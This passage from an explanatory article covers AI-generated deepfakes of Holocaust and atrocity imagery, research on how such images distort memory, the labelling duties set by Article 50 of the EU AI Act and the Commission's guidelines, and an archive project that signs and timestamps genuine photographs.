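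The participants had seen the real images only a short time before, yet the later versions still interfered with their memory. This is most relevant to witnesses and survivors, who have memories that could be distorted. For a pupil who has never seen a photograph of Neuengamme, the risk is seeing the fake first and later judging real photographs by it. The experiment didn't test that, or whether a label would have helped.

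The long false captions on Facebook may mislead people as much as the pictures do. In *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) told 436 young adults about film remakes that did not exist. On average, 49 percent believed each remake was real, and a written description was about as convincing as a deepfake clip. A label that covers only the picture does not correct a false caption.

### What European law requires

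Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts separate duties on companies that provide AI systems and on people and organisations that use them professionally. Providers must add machine-readable marks to generated pictures, sound, video and text. Professional users must disclose deepfakes in a way that people can notice without special software. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* makes clear that a museum that publishes a lifelike camp scene can't rely on OpenAI's hidden watermark to meet this duty.

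The article has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted that summer gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). That extension didn't cover the visible labelling of deepfakes. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Providers and professional users can show that they comply by following a voluntary code that the Commission published in June.

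Pictures made before 2 August don't need to be labelled retroactively. Nearly all the posts in the Hamburg study date from before then, so its figures don't show how well people obey the law. Repeating the study in 2027 would be a useful test of compliance.

Under the Act, a deepfake resembles existing people, objects, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". In guidelines from July, the European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly have existed, so an invented prisoner in a realistic camp would count. A picture can be a deepfake even if its maker doesn't intend to deceive anyone, and the maker has to consider children and others who could be misled more easily.

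If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the maker must still disclose it, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A film, for example, could avoid putting the disclosure in the middle of a scene. The guidelines list realistic Holocaust videos on public social media as an example that doesn't qualify for this lighter rule. A work that is both informative and creative is treated as informative, so a museum panel or documentary with a lifelike scene of a massacre would usually need the ordinary label.

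AI-written text on matters of public interest needs a label unless someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it and either a knowledgeable person has reviewed its substance or an editor has exercised control over it. Checking the spelling isn't enough. This exception doesn't cover pictures, so an editor who approves both an AI-drafted article and a lifelike AI-generated picture can leave the label off the article but still has to label the picture.

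Under the guidelines, a cartoon version of an existing picture of a historical event is not a deepfake. An ink drawing of the village massacre would probably not need a visible label either, since nobody would mistake it for a photograph. The newspaper should label it anyway, because readers would want to know whether an artist or a model interpreted the witnesses' words.

Under the guidelines, turning a black-and-white photograph into colour is standard editing, so the provider doesn't have to mark the result. Replacing a face or substantially changing it does require a mark. The prison portraits from Cambodia would therefore need a mark for the added smiles but possibly not for the guessed skin tones. A museum that cares about the genuine record should disclose both.

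The rules also leave large gaps once a picture circulates. The Act doesn't cover someone who posts deepfakes in a personal capacity, but it treats anyone who regularly earns money this way as a professional user. That should cover many content farms, though a European authority will struggle to fine an anonymous page run from Pakistan. Makers don't have to plan for strangers who copy a picture beyond its expected audience, which is how many labelled pictures lose their labels. The guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve the marks that providers must add. The Digital Services Act does require the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, and it lists prominent marking of deceptive pictures as one measure they may take.

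### Marking the genuine photographs

Archives can also mark what is real. On 23 October 2026, Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, and Google's charity, Google.org, announced funding for the Global Authentic Memory Initiative. The German government is contributing 100,000 euros and Google.org 300,000, according to Tachles' *Gegen Holocaustfälschungen*. The memorials at Dachau and Flossenbürg have run the first pilots.

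The system combines a digital fingerprint of each scanned item with a timestamp and the institution's signature. If the fingerprint works like an ordinary hash, anyone who downloads a photograph can use it to check that the file hasn't changed. The timestamp shows that the file existed by a certain date, and the signature shows which institution vouches for it. The archive could then counter the trick with the brightened image of the mass grave by producing a signed copy that predates the edited one.

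Some experimental evidence supports marking real material. When Pennycook and colleagues added a "verified" mark to some true headlines, the unmarked false ones no longer gained credibility. People may have understood that an unmarked headline was unchecked. Whether they would reason the same way about archive photographs is unknown.

The initiative can cover only what archives have scanned, and 400,000 euros is a small budget for the world's archives. An ordinary hash changes when a platform compresses a picture, so a Facebook copy wouldn't match unless the system also uses a more tolerant fingerprint. A match also can't show that a caption is true, so for a picture like the re-staged one of children in camp uniforms, the archive would need to sign a record of the re-staging too.

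Without waiting for the project, a small museum can publish its genuine photographs with their dates and sources, keep a hash of each original scan, and put any AI-made drawing on a page that links to the photographs. If the drawing later turns up on Facebook without its caption, an image search may lead people to that page.
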